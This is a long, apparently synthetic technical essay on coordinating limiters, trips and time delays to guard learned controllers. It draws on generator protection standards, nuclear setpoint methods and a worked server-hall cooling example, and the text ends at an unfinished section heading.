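# Layered runtime limits for learned controllers: limiters, trips and time delays

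## Limiters, trips and time delays

Layered runtime limits are protective functions that stand between a controller and the machine it runs, and act while the machine is working. The innermost layer corrects the controller's commands but leaves it in control. A layer further out takes the controller, or the whole machine, out of service. Engineers have used such layers in power stations, chemical works and aircraft for decades. The same layers can now help them use learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Examples include a neural network that runs a cooling plant and a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses and operates software tools. Nobody can check such a controller completely before it is used, so its safety depends a good deal on how well the layers make up for that.

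A power-station generator has all the essential parts of a layered system of runtime limits. Current through a winding on its rotor turns the rotor into an electromagnet. As the turbine spins the rotor, the moving field induces a voltage in the stationary coils around it. More rotor current strengthens the field and raises the voltage at the generator's terminals. An automatic voltage regulator measures that voltage, compares it with a set value and adjusts the rotor current to correct any difference.

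When the grid's voltage sags and stays low, the regulator keeps adding current, because that is its only response to low voltage. The winding heats with the square of the current, so 20 per cent too much current (an illustrative figure) produces 44 per cent more heat. The winding can tolerate this for a limited time, given by a known curve for each machine, and the extra current helps support the grid. An overexcitation limiter therefore allows the excess for a set time, then reduces the current to a level the winding can carry indefinitely. The generator keeps producing power but supports the grid's voltage less than it would under the regulator alone. If the current stays high because the limiter has failed or someone has set it wrongly, a protective relay disconnects the machine.

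In North America, regulation requires this order. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid there, adopted the first version of the relevant standard, PRC-019, in 2013. The US federal energy regulator approved the second version, NERC's *Standard PRC-019-2*, in 2015. Under its requirement R1, owners must set the limiters to operate before the protective functions "in order to avoid disconnecting the generator unnecessarily", and must set the protective functions to isolate or de-energise equipment "in order to limit the extent of damage when operating conditions exceed equipment capabilities". NERC's *PRC-019-3* (2023), a draft of the next version, keeps both rules.

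Either requirement would be easy to meet alone. A relay could avoid disconnecting the generator needlessly by never operating, or keep the winding cool by operating at the first sign of excess current. Meeting both confines the relay's setting to a band in which it operates after the limiter but before damage occurs. Coordination means choosing thresholds and delays that put every layer in its proper place in such a band. The drafters seem to have moved towards this view. NERC's *Standard PRC-019-1* (2011), a draft of the first version, gave its purpose as improving reliability by preventing the tripping of generating units, whereas the second version's purpose is to verify coordination.

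In the 2023 draft, R1 has owners of conventional generators verify the order only for steady operating conditions with the regulator working normally. It does not settle how the layers behave in a fast disturbance. The draft governs the order of limiters and relays already in use and does not require anyone to install them. The second version had already clarified how the standard applies to dispersed generation, such as wind and solar farms. The draft adds separate checks for large plants that connect through power electronics, such as solar, wind and battery plants. Their plant-wide and unit-level controls must both act before protection does. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2026-2028* (2025) lists the project behind the draft among those continuing into 2026.

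### What a trip costs

The relay protects the generator by tripping it, and other machines then have to make up the lost output. The loss of voltage support is more serious. A generator with too much rotor current is usually supporting a low voltage, so the trip removes that support just when the grid is short of it. The regulators on neighbouring machines then raise their currents towards the limits set by their own limiters and relays, which makes another trip more likely.

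Trips can also spread when the voltage is too high. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Early on, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer at Granada that was feeding in 355 megawatts. The 400-kilovolt grid was then at 417.9 kilovolts, about 4.5 per cent above nominal, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Wind and solar plants in five provinces, totalling about 930 megawatts, then disconnected within about a second of one another, and the voltage kept rising. At that stage of the investigation, only some of these trips could be attributed to overvoltage protection. Power Magazine's account of the final report describes plants that disconnected prematurely, with trip thresholds set too low or no time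 delay at all.

Early relay trips only partly caused the blackout. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which identified many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how plants regulated voltage. The case is still instructive because weak control in the inner layer combined with early disconnection in the outer layer. Automatic load shedding, the outermost defence, cuts off customers when generation falls short. It started but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

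Tripping a learned controller that runs a cooling plant will not black out a country, but it still does some harm. The plant loses the controller that its owners installed for efficiency, the changeover may disturb the plant, and operators who have sat through several pointless trips are tempted to raise the threshold or switch the trip off. Letting the inner limit act first also helps with diagnosis, because every trip is then evidence that the limiter failed or was not strong enough, and somebody should find out why. The drawback is that a limiter can go on correcting a deteriorating controller for months without anyone noticing, so it needs an alarm beside it.

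### The same parts in a server hall

Suppose a neural network runs the cooling of a server hall. The temperatures, speeds and times in this example are illustrative. The network is the controller, which reads measurements and issues commands. The hall, with its fans, valves and servers, is the plant, the system it controls.

At 28 °C an alarm sounds. An alarm notifies a person and changes no command. At 30 °C, once the reading has stayed there for 30 seconds, a limiter holds the fans at 80 per cent speed or more, whatever the network has asked for, and the network keeps control of everything else. That is what makes it a limiter: it bounds or corrects the commands while the controller stays in service. If the hall reaches 34 °C and remains there for 60 seconds, a trip takes the network out of service and hands the cooling to an ordinary thermostat, the fallback controller. At 40 °C a separate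 switch cuts the power to the servers. The switch is the backstop, the outermost layer, whose job is to act only when every layer inside it has failed. (The generator has only two layers, so its relay is trip and backstop in one.)

Each waiting time is a delay that keeps a layer from acting on a brief excess the plant can tolerate, or on a false one caused, for example, by someone opening a door beside the sensor. The delay also gives the next layer inward time to work. But the hall keeps getting hotter during the delay, so an engineer cannot lengthen it merely to reduce trips.

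If the limiter released as soon as the temperature fell below 30 °C, the fans would slow, the hall would warm and the limiter would act again, perhaps every few minutes for the rest of the day. Engineers therefore give it a lower reset level, say 27 °C, and call the gap between the two levels hysteresis. The trip latches, because cooling the hall does not fix whatever allowed it to reach 34 °C. The network stays out of service until someone, or some deliberate procedure, resets the trip.

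A trip also requires a safe state, a condition in which the plant can remain without harm afterwards. The hall has an obvious one, with the servers off, although their owners would rather avoid it. The choice is harder for a car on a motorway, since stopping in the lane may be more dangerous than driving to the shoulder. An aircraft in flight can't be put into a safe state by a switch, because something must keep flying it.

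### Layers that only repeat each other

More layers do not always make a system safer. Two identical relays on the generator, both measuring rotor current and disconnecting the machine at the same threshold after the same delay, still protect it if one relay fails. If each relay fails on one demand in 100 (an illustrative rate; a demand is an occasion on which a protective layer has to act) and the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. But either relay can disconnect the machine by mistake, so needless trips happen about twice as often as with one relay. The one-in-10,000 figure also no longer holds if a single fault, such as a shared sensor stuck at a low reading, can disable both relays at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

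Most importantly, a pair of duplicate relays has no milder response than disconnection. Duplicate layers do the same job at the same threshold, which protects against hardware failure. Coordinated layers, such as a limiter and a relay, provide a graded response because they take different actions at different times. A second relay therefore can't replace a missing limiter, though a plant may well benefit from both duplicate and coordinated layers.

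Coordinated layers can also act in the wrong order by accident. If an engineer sets the limiter and the trip to the same threshold with no delay on either, the relay will usually act before the limiter can bring the current down, because the relay only has to open a switch. The limiter is then useless in practice.

### Guarding a controller that nobody can fully check

An engineer who writes a rule for a thermostat can read it and work out what it will do at any temperature. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers adjusted in training, and reading them doesn't show what the network will do. Testing every case is impractical too. Suppose the cooling network takes 20 measurements and ten levels of each are enough to describe the hall (again, illustrative figures). That makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a computer that tried a million every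 second would need about three million years. Fewer tests could be enough if the network behaved regularly between the tested points, but training does not by itself guarantee this.

Mathematical proof can sometimes show that a controller is safe when testing cannot. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) cite efforts to build provably safe neural controllers, but they judge that these systems are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees. The standard of proof can also be strict. Commercial aviation requires designers to address any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

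Runtime assurance guards an unverified controller with verified monitors that replace or modify its unsafe commands while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues divide the control system into a primary controller and an assurance mechanism. The primary controller is designed for performance and outputs a proposed command, *u*<sub>des</sub>. The assurance mechanism takes that command and the current state of the plant, *x*, and outputs the actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must keep the plant within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close as possible to *u*<sub>des</sub>. If the proposed command is safe, the mechanism passes it through unchanged.

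The mechanism is useful for learned controllers because it does not depend on what is inside the primary controller. Engineers can focus on verifying the mechanism, which is a small component with one job. That verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time the controller changes.

That job requires a careful definition of "safe". Hobbs and colleagues write each constraint as a function φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*) that must stay at zero or above, and the constraint set *C*<sub>A</sub> holds all the states that satisfy every constraint. This is not yet enough. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it is inside *C*<sub>A</sub>, and it is about to crash. They therefore define a smaller safe set, *C*<sub>S</sub>, inside *C*<sub>A</sub>, with the property that a plant which starts in it stays in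 it:

*x*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub> ⟹ *x*(*t*) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub> for all *t* ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>.

Whether a state belongs to the safe set depends on what the brakes, fans or valves can still do from there. A limiter therefore has to act at or before the edge of *C*<sub>S</sub>, because by the time the system reaches the wall, a command can no longer help.

The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times. These alarms depended on a pilot who could hear them. An automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet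 above the ground. One rescue doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows why a warning cannot replace a limiter when only seconds remain.

Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantees of runtime assurance hold for a mathematical model of the plant and lapse if the real plant differs too much from it. They also insist that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the primary controller and does not replace it. A proof makes the limiter more trustworthy, but the limiter can still fail, so generator practice suggests backing it up with a trip that does not rely on the same model.

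### The order of the work

Thresholds and delays come first in the design, because they depend on what the plant can withstand and must hold for any controller. The inner limit comes next, followed by the outer trip, which has to work when the limit fails, and the fallback that takes over after a trip. Training should follow these steps where the builders have a choice, because a controller trained behind a limiter may learn to behave differently from one that first runs with the limiter in service.

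The final step is a recurring check of the whole arrangement. NERC's 2023 draft requires owners to redo the coordination before making any change that would affect it, and lists new control firmware as an example. Newly trained weights are at least as large a change. The proof behind an assurance mechanism may still hold after retraining, but there is no reason to expect the new controller to push the plant towards its limits as rarely or as slowly as the old one did.

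## Setting thresholds and delays so the inner limit acts first

No protective layer takes effect at the moment the plant crosses its threshold. The sensor lags behind the thing it measures, the layer waits to confirm the reading, a switch or valve has to move, and then the plant itself takes time to respond. The temperature, or whatever quantity the layer guards, keeps rising all the while. Engineers therefore start at the level where harm begins and work inward. For each layer they subtract the distance the plant could still travel before that layer takes hold:

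trip threshold = harm level − sensor error − (fastest rise × total response time of the trip)

The sensor error is in the formula because a sensor that reads low starts the trip late. The product is how much further the plant can climb once the reading has reached the threshold. For the limiter, the trip threshold takes the place of the harm level:

limiter threshold = trip threshold − both sensor errors − (fastest rise × response time of the limiter)

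Both sensor errors count because they can have opposite signs. The limiter's sensor may read low, making the limiter start late, while the trip's sensor reads high, making the trip start early. If the two layers share one sensor, they share its error and the error term cancels, but the shared sensor introduces a possible common-cause failure.

The formulas give only the highest permissible settings. The limiter's threshold must also stay above the plant's normal operating range, or the limiter will interfere with ordinary work. If no value meets both conditions, the engineer needs a faster layer, a better sensor or a plant that heats more slowly. A layer's response time lasts until the quantity stops rising, so the formulas apply only if the layer is strong enough to stop the rise. If the limiter is too weak to do that, lowering its threshold won't help.

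### The server hall, worked through

The thresholds that the server hall had at first, 30 °C for the limiter and 34 °C for the trip, were round numbers with no calculation behind them. Suppose instead that harm begins at 40 °C, each sensor can be wrong by 0.5 °C either way, and the hall can warm by at most 2 °C a minute. (These and all later figures for the hall are illustrative.) The trip takes 90 seconds in all: 15 for the sensor to catch up with the air, 20 for a confirming delay, 5 to hand the cooling to the thermostat and 50 for the extra cooling to stop the rise. So the trip threshold can be no higher than

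40 − 0.5 − (2 × 1.5) = 36.5 °C.

The engineer sets the threshold at 36 °C. In the worst case, the hall is at 36.5 °C when the reading reaches 36 °C, and it then warms another 3 °C to a peak of 39.5 °C.

The limiter has the same sensor lag and the same wait for cooling to take hold, but it confirms the reading in 5 seconds and has nothing to hand over. It takes 70 seconds, which gives

36 − (0.5 + 0.5) − (2 × 70/60) ≈ 32.7 °C.

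The engineer sets the limiter's threshold at 32.5 °C. If the limiter works, the hall peaks at about 35.3 °C. Even a trip sensor that reads half a degree high would then show only 35.8 °C, which does not activate the trip.

The confirming delay is the easiest of these times to change, but every extra 30 seconds lowers the highest allowed trip threshold by one degree. The limiter's threshold must then be lowered too.

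Extra layers also use up room below the harm level. The hall's backstop switch would now act too late at 40 °C, because that is the harm level. If the switch stops the rise within 15 seconds, it can be set no higher than 39 °C. The trip must now act before the backstop does, so its threshold can be no higher than 35 °C, and the limiter's no higher than about 31.7 °C, a degree lower than without the backstop.

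### Where the fastest rise comes from

The trip must be set 3.5 °C below the harm level, and the rate of rise accounts for 3 °C of that margin. That rate therefore deserves more attention than the sensors usually get.

An engineer could look through the hall's records for the fastest rise they contain. But the records come from the old controller, which may never have stopped the fans while the servers were working flat out. A newly trained network might do exactly that. The safer figure is the rate under the worst command that can reach the plant, and for a server hall physics supplies it. With no cooling at all, the hall warms at the rate at which the servers release heat divided by the heat needed to warm the hall by one degree. Servers that release 200 kilowatts, in a hall that needs 6,000 kilojoules per degree, warm it by one degree every 30 seconds, or 2 °C a minute. (For some controllers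 nobody can calculate such a rate.)

Now suppose the owners fill the empty racks, so that the servers release 400 kilowatts. The hall can then warm twice as fast, although nobody has retrained the network or changed any setting.

| | Rise of 2 °C a minute | Rise of 4 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Highest permissible trip threshold | 36.5 °C | 33.5 °C |
| Hottest the hall gets with the trip at 36 °C | 39.5 °C | 42.5 °C |
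| Highest permissible limiter threshold with the trip at 36 °C | 32.7 °C | 30.3 °C |
| Hottest the hall gets with the limiter at 32.5 °C | 35.3 °C | 37.7 °C |

Both margins are now gone. If the limiter fails, the trip lets the hall reach 42.5 °C, well past the harm level. The trip will probably take the network out of service even if the limiter works. Even with perfect sensors, the hall would peak at about 37.2 °C after 17 or 18 seconds above 36 °C. It would then have to cool by more than a degree within two or three seconds to keep the trip's 20-second confirming delay from running out.

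Lowering the trip threshold to 33.5 °C and the limiter threshold to about 27.8 °C would, in theory, make the limiter act before the trip again. But if the hall usually runs at 27 °C, the limiter would be active for much of the day and the network would rarely control the fans. The owners would do better to speed up the cooling or run the hall cooler from the start.

### How nuclear plants allow for error

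Federal rules require operators of US nuclear plants to make the same kind of subtraction. Where a variable has a safety limit, automatic protection must be set to correct the situation before the variable exceeds that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable method in Regulatory Guide 1.105. The guide's fourth revision, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses a 2018 standard from the International Society of Automation, which has since republished it with the label R2025.

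The method treats time and error separately. Engineers first model the accident to find the analytical limit, the latest value at which protection can start and still keep the plant within its safety limit. According to ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a companion to the standard, this modelling accounts for the instruments' assumed response times but not normally for their accuracy. Engineers then leave a margin for instrument error between the analytical limit and the trip setpoint. In the server hall, the analytical limit would be 37 °C, the harm level less the 3 °C rise, and the margin for sensor error would lower the setpoint to 36.5 °C.

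The nuclear method gives the same result as the hall's up to this point, but it combines several errors differently. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) sets out the calculation for a reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Random errors with no common cause are as likely to push a reading up as down, and they seldom all reach their extremes together in the same direction. Engineers therefore square them, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a smaller total than adding the errors directly. They add errors with a common cause directly, and do the same with a bias, an error that always pushes the same way. If nobody knows which way a bias pushes, they add it in the worse direction.

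The hall's sensor error of 0.5 °C could itself be such a combination, since a calibration error of 0.4 °C and a drift of 0.3 °C give √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 °C, compared with 0.7 °C if they are simply added. If the limiter's sensor also hangs in a draught and always reads 0.2 °C low, that bias raises its total error to 0.7 °C. The limiter's highest permissible threshold then falls to just under 32.5 °C, which makes the setting very slightly too high. As Arnholt notes, calibration can remove a bias whose size and direction are known.

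An engineer can apply the same discount to the limiter's error and the trip's error together if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. The square root of 0.5² + 0.5² is about 0.7 °C, where plain addition gives 1 °C, so the limiter's threshold could rise to almost 33 °C. If warm exhaust air reaches only the trip's sensor, the trip always starts early, and the engineer has to add that error in full. If a technician calibrates both sensors against the same faulty thermometer, both layers act late or both act early. Their order stays the same, but if they act late, the hall gets closer to harm.

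The 2018 standard, as quoted by NRC, also requires an interval for each random error that engineers can be 95 per cent confident contains at least 95 per cent of errors. The confidence level is needed because they estimate the error from a sample of instruments, which may be unrepresentative. If the errors are symmetrical, up to one in 40 may still lie beyond the dangerous end of the interval. Where there are too few data for statistics, the engineer has to choose a bounding value and document the basis for it.

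The allowance needed for drift depends on whether an instrument's drift in one period is independent of its drift in the next. ISA traces the standard to the mid-1970s, when US plants filed many reports citing inadequate allowance for drift. NRC gives the example of a transmitter whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25 per cent of span every six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. Adding the four six-month drifts gives 1 per cent, while their root sum of squares is 0.5 per cent. On a sensor with a span of 50 °C, these are 0.5 °C and 0.25 °C. The smaller figure is right if the instrument drifts at random from one six-month period to the next, but an instrument that drifts steadily in one direction needs the larger one.

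When engineers calculate the gap between the analytical limit and the setpoint, the cautious choice is a large estimate of error. A small estimate is more cautious when they test whether an instrument has drifted suspiciously far, because a large allowance would hide a fault.

ISA accepts a graded approach, with less rigour, for settings that the accident analysis doesn't rely on. This fits a limiter and a trip quite well, because an error in the trip's threshold may damage the plant, while an error in the limiter's usually causes a needless trip. It would be reasonable to calculate the trip's margin to the nuclear standard and the limiter's more roughly. In a server hall, the rate of rise matters six times as much to the trip as the sensor statistics, so it would be less reasonable to refine the statistics and then guess the rate.

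### By threshold, by delay or by curve

In the server hall, the limiter has a lower threshold than the trip. This is the simplest way to make the limiter act first, and it suits quantities that rise gradually and cause harm at a fairly definite level.

The layers can also share one threshold and differ only in their delays. NERC's guidance allows identical setpoints for a limiter and a trip inside one device, provided that the trip's delay is long enough for the limiter to bring the quantity back down. The restriction to one device makes sense because both functions then use the same measurement, so no difference between sensors can reverse the order. PowerWorld's *Over Excitation Limiter Model*, part of the documentation for a power grid simulator, describes this arrangement. The limiter's timer starts when the current in the generator's field winding (the winding on the rotor) exceeds a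 set level, and the generator trips if the current stays above the same level for a separate delay.

When the limiter and the trip share a threshold, the trip's confirming delay must also cover the time the quantity takes to fall back below that threshold. In the server hall, with a rise of 2 °C a minute, the limiter takes 70 seconds to stop the rise, and by then the hall is 2.3 °C above the shared threshold. If the hall cools at 1 °C a minute, it needs another 140 seconds to return. The confirming delay therefore has to exceed 210 seconds, which lengthens the trip's total response from 90 seconds to 280. If the limiter fails, the hall warms by 9.3 °C in that time, so the shared threshold can be no higher than about 30.2 °C. With separate thresholds, the limiter could wait until 32.7 °C. A shared threshold works better where the limiter can reduce the quantity much faster than the quantity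 does harm, as with the current in a generator's winding.

With either arrangement, a fixed delay has to suit every size of excess. A plant that can tolerate a small excess for minutes and a large one for seconds gets a poor bargain from this. A delay short enough for the large excess causes needless trips on the small one, and a delay long enough for the small excess allows damage at the large one. Engineers therefore let the delay shrink as the excess grows, and call the resulting rule an inverse-time curve. The order then has to hold all the way along it:

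limiter time < trip time < damage time, at every level the plant can reach.

Each gap also has to leave enough time for the inner layer to finish its work.

### A generator's curves

A limiter can produce an inverse-time curve with a simple running total. Benmouyal (2007), in *The Impact of Synchronous Generators Excitation Supply on Protection and Relays*, describes an overexcitation limiter that does nothing until the current in the field winding exceeds 1.05 times its full-load value. Above that level a total starts to climb from a negative value, at a speed proportional to the excess. When the total passes zero, the limiter begins to lower the voltage across the winding. With the current *I* as a multiple of its rated value, the delay for a steady excess is

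*t* = *K* / (*I* − 1.05),

where the constant *K* depends on the settings. Twice the excess over 1.05 gives half the delay.

The winding's tolerance follows a curve with a different shape:

*t* = 33.75 / (*I*² − 1).

The current is squared because the winding heats in proportion to the square of the current. The 1 stands for the heat that the cooling removes at rated current, so at *I* = 1 the allowed time is infinite. The formula allows 33.75 units of excess heat to build up. At 1.25 times rated current, the excess grows by 0.5625 units a second and reaches that limit in 60 seconds.

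NERC's worked example uses a generator rated at 794 MVA (megavolt-amperes), with a limiter and two trips. The trip times below are interpolated between the levels listed in the example.

| At about 1.25 times rated field current | Time after the excess begins | Time left before damage |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter acts | about 24 s | 36 s |
| One trip acts | roughly 38 s | 22 s |
| The other trip acts | roughly 41 s | 19 s |
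| Damage, by the formula | 60 s | none |

The limiter has about 14 seconds to bring the current down before a trip disconnects the generator, which is enough only if the current can fall quickly. Benmouyal explains that the winding's inductance prevents its current from changing at once, and puts the typical time constant, with the generator disconnected from the grid, at a few seconds. If the time constant is five seconds, for example, and the limiter lowers the voltage to the value that would sustain rated current, the excess falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent in about eight seconds. In the middle of the range, then, the limiter brings the current down a few seconds before the trip would act.

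A fixed delay would do much worse on the same machine. A trip that always waited 41 seconds would act later than the damage formula allows at any current above about 1.35 times the rated value. Protecting the winding at 2.3 times rated current would require a delay under eight seconds, which would leave unused most of the minute that the winding can tolerate at 1.25 times rated current.

### The ends of the range

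A limiter that acts in time at one current may act too late at another, because curves with different shapes tend to cross somewhere. If *K* is 4.8 seconds (an illustrative value), Benmouyal's limiter acts after 24 seconds at 1.25 times rated current. But at high currents its delay is roughly inversely proportional to the current, while the damage time is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the current, so the limiter becomes too slow near six times rated current. It also becomes too slow below about 1.07 times rated current, because its delay grows without bound as the current approaches 1.05 times rated, where the damage time is still finite.

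NERC's trips have the same weakness, at less extreme currents. The listed trip times cross the damage formula's limit near 2.3 times rated current, where the formula allows just under eight seconds. The outer relay also crosses that limit near 1.11 times rated current, where the formula allows about 145 seconds. NERC does not report these crossings, which are calculated here from the example's figures.

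The lower one seems less worrying. An excess of 11 per cent gives an operator more than two minutes to respond to an alarm. The formula probably underestimates this time, because it assumes that all the excess heat stays in the winding, whereas a hotter winding loses heat faster. The lower one would matter mainly if the limiter and the other trip had both failed and nobody was watching.

At the upper end, the outcome depends on the exciter, which supplies the field winding. Benmouyal gives the steady current as the exciter's voltage divided by the winding's resistance, so holding 2.3 times rated current takes 2.3 times the voltage needed at rated current. An exciter whose maximum voltage, called its ceiling, is only 2 times that needed at rated current (this figure and the next few are illustrative) can't sustain a current at which the trips come too late. The crossing therefore does no harm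 on that machine, leaving aside the brief currents that a nearby fault on the grid can induce in the winding.

With a ceiling of 2.5 and a time constant of five seconds, the current would take about ten seconds to rise from its rated value to 2.3. By then the winding would have absorbed roughly three-quarters of the heat it can tolerate, and it would reach its limit about two seconds later. Curves drawn for a steady current don't describe this rise well, so an engineer who is worried about it should add up the heat second by second.

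A trip setting can't rely on either of two other things that might keep the current below 2.3. The first is a fall in terminal voltage. Many exciters take their power from the generator's own terminals, so their ceiling falls with the terminal voltage. At 80 per cent voltage, a ceiling of 2.5 becomes 2. But if the regulator's voltage sensor fails and reads low, the regulator will drive the exciter to its full ceiling while the real voltage is normal. The second is a hard limit, such as the one in PowerWorld's model, which caps the excitation immediately at a chosen current. This limit is part of the excitation controls, and the trip has to cover their failure.

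### What a timer keeps after an excursion

All these times assume a single, steady excess. In practice, a current or temperature may rise, fall back and rise again, and the outcome then depends heavily on what the timers do between excesses.

In PowerWorld's model, the limiter's timers return to zero as soon as the current falls below the set level. Suppose a generator runs at 1.25 times rated current for 20 seconds, drops to rated current for 5 seconds and repeats the pattern. A limiter that needs 24 continuous seconds of overcurrent never acts, and neither do trips that need 38 and 41 seconds. But the winding gains 11.25 units of excess heat in each burst and, by the formula, loses none at rated current. Although every layer works as set, the winding reaches its damage limit of 33.75 units at the end of the third burst, 70 seconds after the start.

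Benmouyal's overexcitation limiter avoids this because its running total winds down gradually when the current falls. If it winds down a quarter as fast as it climbed (again an illustrative figure), it loses little during a five-second gap, and the limiter acts about five seconds into the second burst. His example of a volts-per-hertz limiter, which limits the ratio of voltage to frequency, does reset to zero. Engineers use the term "timer with memory" for a timer that keeps part of an earlier excess. Ideally its total should fall at about the rate at which the plant cools. A total that falls faster understates the stored heat, while one that falls more slowly makes the limiter intervene when the plant has already recovered.

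Keeping a count of past excess in only one layer is not enough to make the limiter act first. If the limiter resets to zero between bursts but the trip keeps its whole count, the trip reaches 38 seconds of accumulated excess 18 seconds into the second burst and disconnects the generator before the limiter has acted. The limiter would have acted first under a steady excess, but the five-second pause reverses the order.

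The server hall has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the reading dips below 36 °C for a moment every 19 seconds, the trip's 20-second confirming delay never runs out. A learned controller that keeps overshooting and correcting near the threshold could produce this pattern without anyone intending it. One remedy is to count the seconds above 36 °C within, say, the last minute and trip when they pass a set total. The trip would still ignore a single brief excess but would respond to a series of them.

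### Layers that measure different things

In the cases so far, the limiter and the trip measure the same quantity, but they often measure different ones. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-019-3* (2023) records that the drafters considered requiring coordination only between functions that monitor the same parameter. They decided against it because engineers already coordinate functions that monitor different parameters, to prevent unnecessary trips. One of their examples is a volts-per-hertz limiter that acts before an overvoltage trip.

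The order in which that pair acts can depend on frequency, although neither setting specifies one. In Benmouyal's example, the volts-per-hertz limiter acts when voltage divided by frequency exceeds 1.07, with both expressed as multiples of their normal values. If an overvoltage trip set at 1.10 (an illustrative value) backs it up, the limiter acts first at normal frequency, at a voltage of 1.07. But if the frequency is 5 per cent high, the limiter doesn't act until the voltage reaches 1.12, so the trip operates first. The order reverses once the frequency is more than about 2.8 per cent above normal. Engineers can find such cases by converting both settings to the same quantity and then varying everything else that the conversion depends on.

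Distance between the sensors has a similar effect. At a solar or wind plant, a central controller typically measures voltage on the grid side of the main transformer, while protection may measure it elsewhere in the plant. NERC advises engineers to account for the voltage difference, since a large drop can disrupt the coordination of settings with too little margin. In the server hall, the limiter might measure the air returning to the coolers and the trip the air at the front of the racks. If the returning air is 8 °C warmer, the two thresholds can't be compared without adjusting for that difference.

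A limiter can also be set to act before its own trip and still act after a relay that nobody thought of as part of the set. NERC's *Guidelines and Technical Basis*, drafted for another standard, PRC-025, warns that relays that respond to the generator's load may operate while the regulator is supporting a low grid voltage, unless their settings allow for the extra output. The excitation limiter may start to reduce the excess after as little as one second, or it may take much longer. Before checking the order, an engineer therefore has to list every function that could disconnect the plant, including those that protect against something else.

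A study covers only the settings used in it, and planned settings sometimes differ from installed ones. The draft of PRC-019-3 therefore calls for the final study to use the "as-left" settings, the values actually in the devices when the generator returns to service. The draft would also drop the existing five-year review. The reasoning is that its rule about studying changes in advance makes the review unnecessary, because the capabilities, controls and protection of these generators don't shift gradually between changes.

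Experience with the five-year reviews gives some reason for doubt. In *PRC-019-2 Revalidation Lessons Learned*, a post for the plant-services company NAES, Schlottmann sees a trend in which owners repeat the study, find layers set to act in the wrong order and have to report themselves, even though the first study had shown the limiters and protection to be coordinated. He attributes this to the industry's growing knowledge of which components a study must include. One practitioner's impression is weak evidence, but if he is right, many of the first studies were incomplete, and a rule that requires a new study only when the plant changes would leave such errors in place. The drafters' other assumption doesn't apply to a server hall. Filters clog and owners add servers a few at a time, so the fastest rise can gradually increase without any single change that seems to justify a new calculation.

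## Building the inner limit

Thresholds and delays determine when a limiter acts, but the engineer also has to decide how it changes the command. The options range from a fixed cap, which takes one line of code, to an optimisation program that needs a model of the plant. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training software by trial and error, real systems rarely execute a neural network's command directly, and the correcting step is part of the control architecture.

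### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp keeps a command within a fixed range. If the cooling network may run the fans only between 30 and 100 per cent, a request for 10 per cent becomes 30, and a request for 60 goes through unchanged. (All figures for the hall, and for a trolley that appears later, are illustrative.) The engineer needs to know only the range, but the clamp guarantees only that the command stays inside it, not that the hall stays cool. Thirty per cent may be ample at night and far too little when every server is busy, yet a fixed clamp sets the same minimum in both cases. The hall's limiter does better because its floor of 80 per cent applies only above a temperature threshold, which makes it a clamp whose range depends on the state of the plant.

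Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard clamps, which don't change commands inside the range, from smooth ones, which gradually reduce the size of commands as they near the limit. For a range of −1 to 1, the function tanh(*u*) is a smooth clamp that turns a command of 0.5 into 0.46 and a command of 1 into 0.76. Some control software needs a function without corners, but a smooth clamp also changes commands that needed no correction.

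A rate limit caps how far the command may move in a given time, so it needs the last command and the time since then. If the fans are running at 100 per cent and may change by one percentage point a second, they take 70 seconds to reach a network output of 30 per cent. This reduces strain on the motors and gives other layers time to act, but the fans still end up at 30 per cent.

A rate limit also slows good commands. If it comes after the hall's limiter, raising the fans from 30 to 80 per cent takes 50 seconds. The hall can warm by another 1.7 °C in that time, so the limiter's threshold must be lowered by the same amount. It is better to put the rate limit before the limiter, or to restrict only how fast the fans slow down.

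Even functions this simple need testing with bad input. CERN's *Limits*, part of the documentation for a control-software library from the European particle-physics laboratory, describes what the library's clamp and rate limiter return in odd cases. If the input is "not a number", the value that software produces when it divides zero by zero, both functions return the smallest positive number the computer can represent, which is effectively zero. That is the worst possible command for the fans, though it may suit some other equipment, and it is below the clamp's own floor of 30 per cent. If no time has passed since the last command, the rate limiter returns the largest number the computer can represent. It also lets the first valid command after a reset through unchecked, because it has no earlier command to compare it with.

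Putting the clamp after the rate limiter solves much of this because the clamp turns the tiny number into 30 per cent and the enormous one into 100. It can't correct a "not a number" that reaches it directly, so the software should catch that value earlier and raise an alarm. A rate limiter should also compare each request with the last command it let through. If it used the previous request instead, a repeated request would go through in full the second time.

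### Masks, shields and replacements

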